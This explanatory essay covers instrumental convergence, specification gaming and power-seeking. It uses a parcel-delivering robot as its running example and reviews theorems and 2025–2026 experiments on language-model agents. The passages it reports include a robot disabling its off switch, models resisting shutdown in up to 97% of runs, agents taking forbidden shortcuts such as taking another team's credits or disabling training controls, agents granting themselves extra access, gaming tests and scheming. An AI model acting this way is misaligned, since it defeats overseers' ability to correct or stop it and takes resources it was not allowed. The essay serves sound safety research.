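Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes the general problem. Designers choose a score, *U*, for the agent to maximise because the highest-scoring option they have thought of is also good by their own standard, *V*. But the agent searches a larger set of options, which may include one with a higher *U* and a much lower *V*. In the parcel errand, *U* is the value of a delivered parcel minus a penalty for the steps taken, and the designers had considered only plans that use the key.

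The entry's example comes from a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise how much better it becomes at compressing its sensory data. He expected this goal to lead the AI to do science and make art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, replied that the AI could score higher by building a device that encrypts regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Data that had looked random would then become easy to compress.

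People may overlook such options because they search for plans they would like themselves. They may also be unable to imagine what a more capable agent can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a chess novice who can't foresee all of a strong program's moves but knows that it won't knock over the board.

Tests can also miss the problem. A robot with a weak arm uses the key in every test, and its behaviour changes only when it gets a stronger arm.

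### Forbidding one plan at a time

The designers could add "door undamaged" to the goal. The regression rule then excludes forcing the door, because that action deletes a fact in the subgoal. But if the robot can lift the door off its hinges in one step, it has another seven-step plan, and this one leaves the door undamaged. If the designers forbid that as well, the robot may remove a wall panel.

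Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imaginary AI that tries to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, to a new drug that the penalties don't cover, and to paying people to administer heroin. Each correction appears to work until the AI becomes capable enough to find the next option.

The pattern requires an agent that selects plans by their results, too many similar plans for anyone to list, and designers who can't state exactly what they want. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square works because no other square serves the same purpose. The designers could check every way through the door when the robot had its original 17 actions, but they probably can't if it has an arm that can cut, lift and unscrew things.

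Arbital therefore recommends allowing only approved kinds of plan instead of banning bad ones. The robot's original table worked this way, since it contained no action for forcing a door. But if the lock jams, the robot fails even when there is a harmless way in that nobody has approved.

One commenter on the entry doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises a simple score with improvised penalties, because the approach looked obviously bound to fail. On that view, the problem is a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals altogether.

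### Penalties for side effects

Even the ordinary plan has side effects, since it leaves the storeroom unlocked and the key still in the robot's grip. The planner treats all states that satisfy the goal as equally good, apart from how hard they are to reach.

Designers can penalize the robot for every change it makes, so that they don't have to foresee each kind of damage. The table shows the scores of four plans, which earn 1 for delivery and lose 0.03 for each step and *p* for each change.

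| Plan | Steps | What is different at the end | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Force the door | 7 | Parcel's location, lock, door's condition | 0.79 − 3*p* |
| Use the key and keep it | 8 | Parcel's location, lock, key's location | 0.76 − 3*p* |
| Use the key and put it back | 9 | Parcel's location, lock | 0.73 − 2*p* |
| Do nothing | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

If *p* is below 0.06, the robot forces the door. If *p* is above 0.365, it does nothing. Between these values, it uses the key and puts it back, which is what the designers would want.

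Penalizing each change works only if the model represents the damage. If it has no fact for the door's condition, forcing the door counts as two changes and scores 0.79 − 2*p*, which is higher than the score for returning the key at every value of *p*. A simple count also treats a broken door as no worse than a misplaced key. To give the changes different weights, the designers have to list the ones that matter, which they were trying to avoid.

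They also have to decide what to compare the final state with. If they use the starting state, and a colleague borrows the key during the errand, the robot can reduce its penalty by taking the key back. Comparing with what would have happened without the robot avoids this, but the robot then has to predict that correctly.

### Subgoals that many goals share

Suppose that instead of fetching a parcel, the robot has to count the boxes in the storeroom, water a plant there or check the window. Planning backward from any of these goals leads to "robot in storeroom", then "door open", then "robot holds key". Someone who knew only that the goal involved the storeroom could predict that the robot would fetch the key. Money, information and computing power are useful for an even wider range of goals.

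Staying switched on is useful for nearly all goals. If the table lists "robot switched on" as a precondition of every action, that fact appears in every subgoal. When nothing threatens it, the robot doesn't have to do anything about it. But suppose a colleague switches the robot off during one errand in ten, every other step is certain to work, and the robot can disable the switch in one step. Disabling the switch raises the chance of delivery from 0.9 to 1. This gain of 0.1 exceeds the step's penalty of 0.03, so the planner includes the step, even though it assigns no value to the robot staying on after the delivery.

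*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals will share subgoals such as these. In the case of the switch, the argument needs several assumptions:

- The goal concerns results in the world and attaches no cost to disabling the switch.
- The agent's horizon extends beyond the moment when someone might switch it off.
- The model represents the switch and predicts that disabling it will work.
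- The gain exceeds the cost. If the risk of being switched off were only 2%, the extra step wouldn't be worthwhile.

The argument also fails if the agent isn't needed for the rest of the plan. Once the robot has asked a colleague to fetch the parcel, it makes no difference whether the robot is on. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving itself would only delay the delivery.

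### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made part of this argument precise. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the value of acting as well as possible, and *R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The multiplier in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

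In the main example, an agent can shut down, go left or go right. If it shuts down, it stays in one state forever. If it goes right, it can choose between two states and remain in either. When each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Either of the two states on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

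The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown better than going right, exchanging the rewards of the shutdown state and a suitable state on the right reverses the preference. Each arrangement of rewards that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with one that doesn't, so at least half of all arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this lower bound to three-quarters for the same example, roughly because there are four states where the agent could stay and only one of them is shutdown.

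The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that considers only the next state has no reason to keep options open. The same mathematics suggests that agents will tend to avoid breaking a vase, because a broken vase leaves fewer options, so keeping options open isn't always harmful. Turner and colleagues prove their results only for optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They don't establish when gaining power means taking it from others.

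Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that the agent adds up rewards over time. If one position lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with randomly drawn preferences over final outcomes is more likely than not to choose it. However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all options in a way that predicts such an agent's choice.

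Suppose an agent has two options that affect which of four outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome takes the first option, because it is then certain to avoid that outcome. An agent that likes only one takes the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. We can predict more about an agent that could gain nearly complete control, because almost any preferences would make that control attractive if the downsides were small enough.

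Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random and finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires and keep more choices for later. He finds no general tendency to survive, self-improve or acquire resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

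In a later exchange, Gallow adds that an agent that picks a complete plan at the start and keeps to it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. This is true, but the agent can still be more likely to take some actions than others. If nine out of ten available plans begin with fetching the key, the best one probably does too.

### Why trained systems may not behave this way

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) bases much of the opposing case on the fact that nobody sets an AI's goals by shuffling rewards at random. Suppose a person values helping an old woman across the street and is horrified by the idea of robbing her. Swapping those values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts increases the number of swaps that favour crime without making crime more likely,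 because the likelihood depends on how a person's upbringing, or an AI's training, produces values.

Thorstad also replaces the example's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. Either designers can make agents safe by adding a large network of harmless states, or the number of states is weak evidence of what a real agent will do.

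An agent might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Money would help most people get what they want, but few would rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. The case for catastrophe depends on agents pursuing power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments show that agents would do this.

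These are strong objections to treating the theorems as forecasts. They have less bearing on the robot with the stronger arm, which forces the door because its designers left a penalty out of its objective. Thorstad replies to such cases that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. His test shows how the model answers a question about harm, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do during a long task.

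Another dispute is whether capable agents must pursue outcomes at all. According to one argument, an agent whose choices don't maximise some utility function will accept sure losses, so training should eliminate such agents. Tarsney is sceptical. Even if the argument is right, the utility function need not concern distant results. A robot's utility function could assign 1 to every history in which the robot stops when told to and 0 to every other. A robot that maximised this function would be consistent and would never disable its off switch.

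A trained system may also act out of habit. A robot that has practised thousands of errands with the key may never consider the door's hinges. According to Arbital, habits should explain less of a system's behaviour as it improves. An observer might describe a weak chess program as one that tends to move its pawns, but a very strong one is best described as making the moves that win. A commenter asked whether two superhuman programs could still have recognisable styles. They could if several moves win equally well, so habits may survive wherever they barely interfere with the agent's goal.

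### Tests on language models

Rates of instrumental behaviour in experiments on language-model agents have varied widely with the setup. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction not to.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in an environment where researchers had reported resistance to shutdown. The model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority. This is evidence against an independent drive to survive, but it is consistent with back-chaining, in which staying on is a subgoal of finishing the task.

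*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues that put 16 models in crisis scenarios. The models acted to preserve themselves, but a harmful action was the only way to protect their goal, so they may just have been solving the problem they faced. According to the review, this study and an earlier one are weak evidence for self-preservation. Neither tested slower strategies, such as gathering resources or hiding abilities.

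*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models in more ordinary situations. The models were given seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling a control that would end a training run. Each model attempted every task three times in each of eight conditions. A program checked the final state of the files and services, so the main results didn't depend on interpreting the models' reasoning.

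The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows six of the conditions, with 210 runs in each.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rule about the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
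| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The models took the shortcut more often when it helped them finish, as the instrumental argument predicts. Describing success as critical made no difference. In one task where the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. In a follow-up with those two models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to four. Giving the models an approved way to report the problem had the same effect.

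Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. In most cases, the model tried the official route first and turned to the shortcut when that route stalled. The 5.1% also includes runs in which the shortcut was permitted, so it doesn't measure how often the model disobeyed.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer, looking for power-seeking actions beyond what each task required. A model asked to configure remote logins might, for example, also give itself permanent access. In some runs, the researchers warned the model in its prompt that it would be terminated if it passed too few tests. Across 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. The language models that judged the logs tended to flag too much, so the researchers corrected the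 rates with human labels. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges caught every case. Models gamed the tests and resisted changes to the goal more often than they sought power.

Elstner summarises a 2026 study of four realistic settings in which agents could scheme to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. Scheming rates were near zero, except that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 3% in one setting. Prompts designed to encourage agency could raise the rates sharply, but prompts taken from real products rarely did.

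The low rates are reassuring about how these models behave in ordinary tasks. But the tasks were short, and even an agent that plans well has little to gain from acquiring resources when it will finish in a few minutes.

### Limiting how the agent chooses

One proposal is to shorten the agent's horizon, so that it gains nothing from steps that only help much later. This can make the parcel robot's behavior worse, because with a horizon of seven steps it can find the plan that forces the door but not the eight-step plan that uses the key. If the designers add a learned value for the final state, the robot can plan with the key again, but the value also makes it count the distant results that the short horizon was meant to exclude.

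Another approach is to have the agent stop at a plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. This makes it less likely to choose a strange, extreme plan. However, according to Arbital, a plan that is good enough by the agent's score may still be bad by human standards. The agent could still settle on forcing the door, which is an easy plan to find.

A person could also approve each plan before the robot carries it out. The reviewer would probably reject "force the door" but might approve "open the door", and reviewers are least reliable on plans they would never have thought of. If the planner searches for plans that reviewers will approve, it will also tend to find plans whose harm they overlook, much as it finds plans that its own model overrates. In the comments on Arbital's entry about unblocked strategies, one participant expects agents guided by human approval to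 avoid the problem, while the other expects them to end up maximising something over a wide range of options once someone works out the details.

A system that only answers questions takes no actions itself, but many proposals for using one have people ask it for plans and carry them out. If a colleague asks for the quickest way to get the parcel, the system may still suggest forcing the door. The colleague can refuse, which is a safeguard when the harm is this obvious.

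An agent that imitates people does not need to score plans by their results. A robot that copies its colleagues will use the key because they do. But people plan too, so Arbital argues that a system that imitates them accurately must represent their planning internally. A less accurate imitator might copy the familiar movements but fail when the key is missing. Arbital also objects more broadly that much of an advanced AI's usefulness comes from working out how to reach a result, so removing that ability to make the AI safer may also remove the reason for building it.
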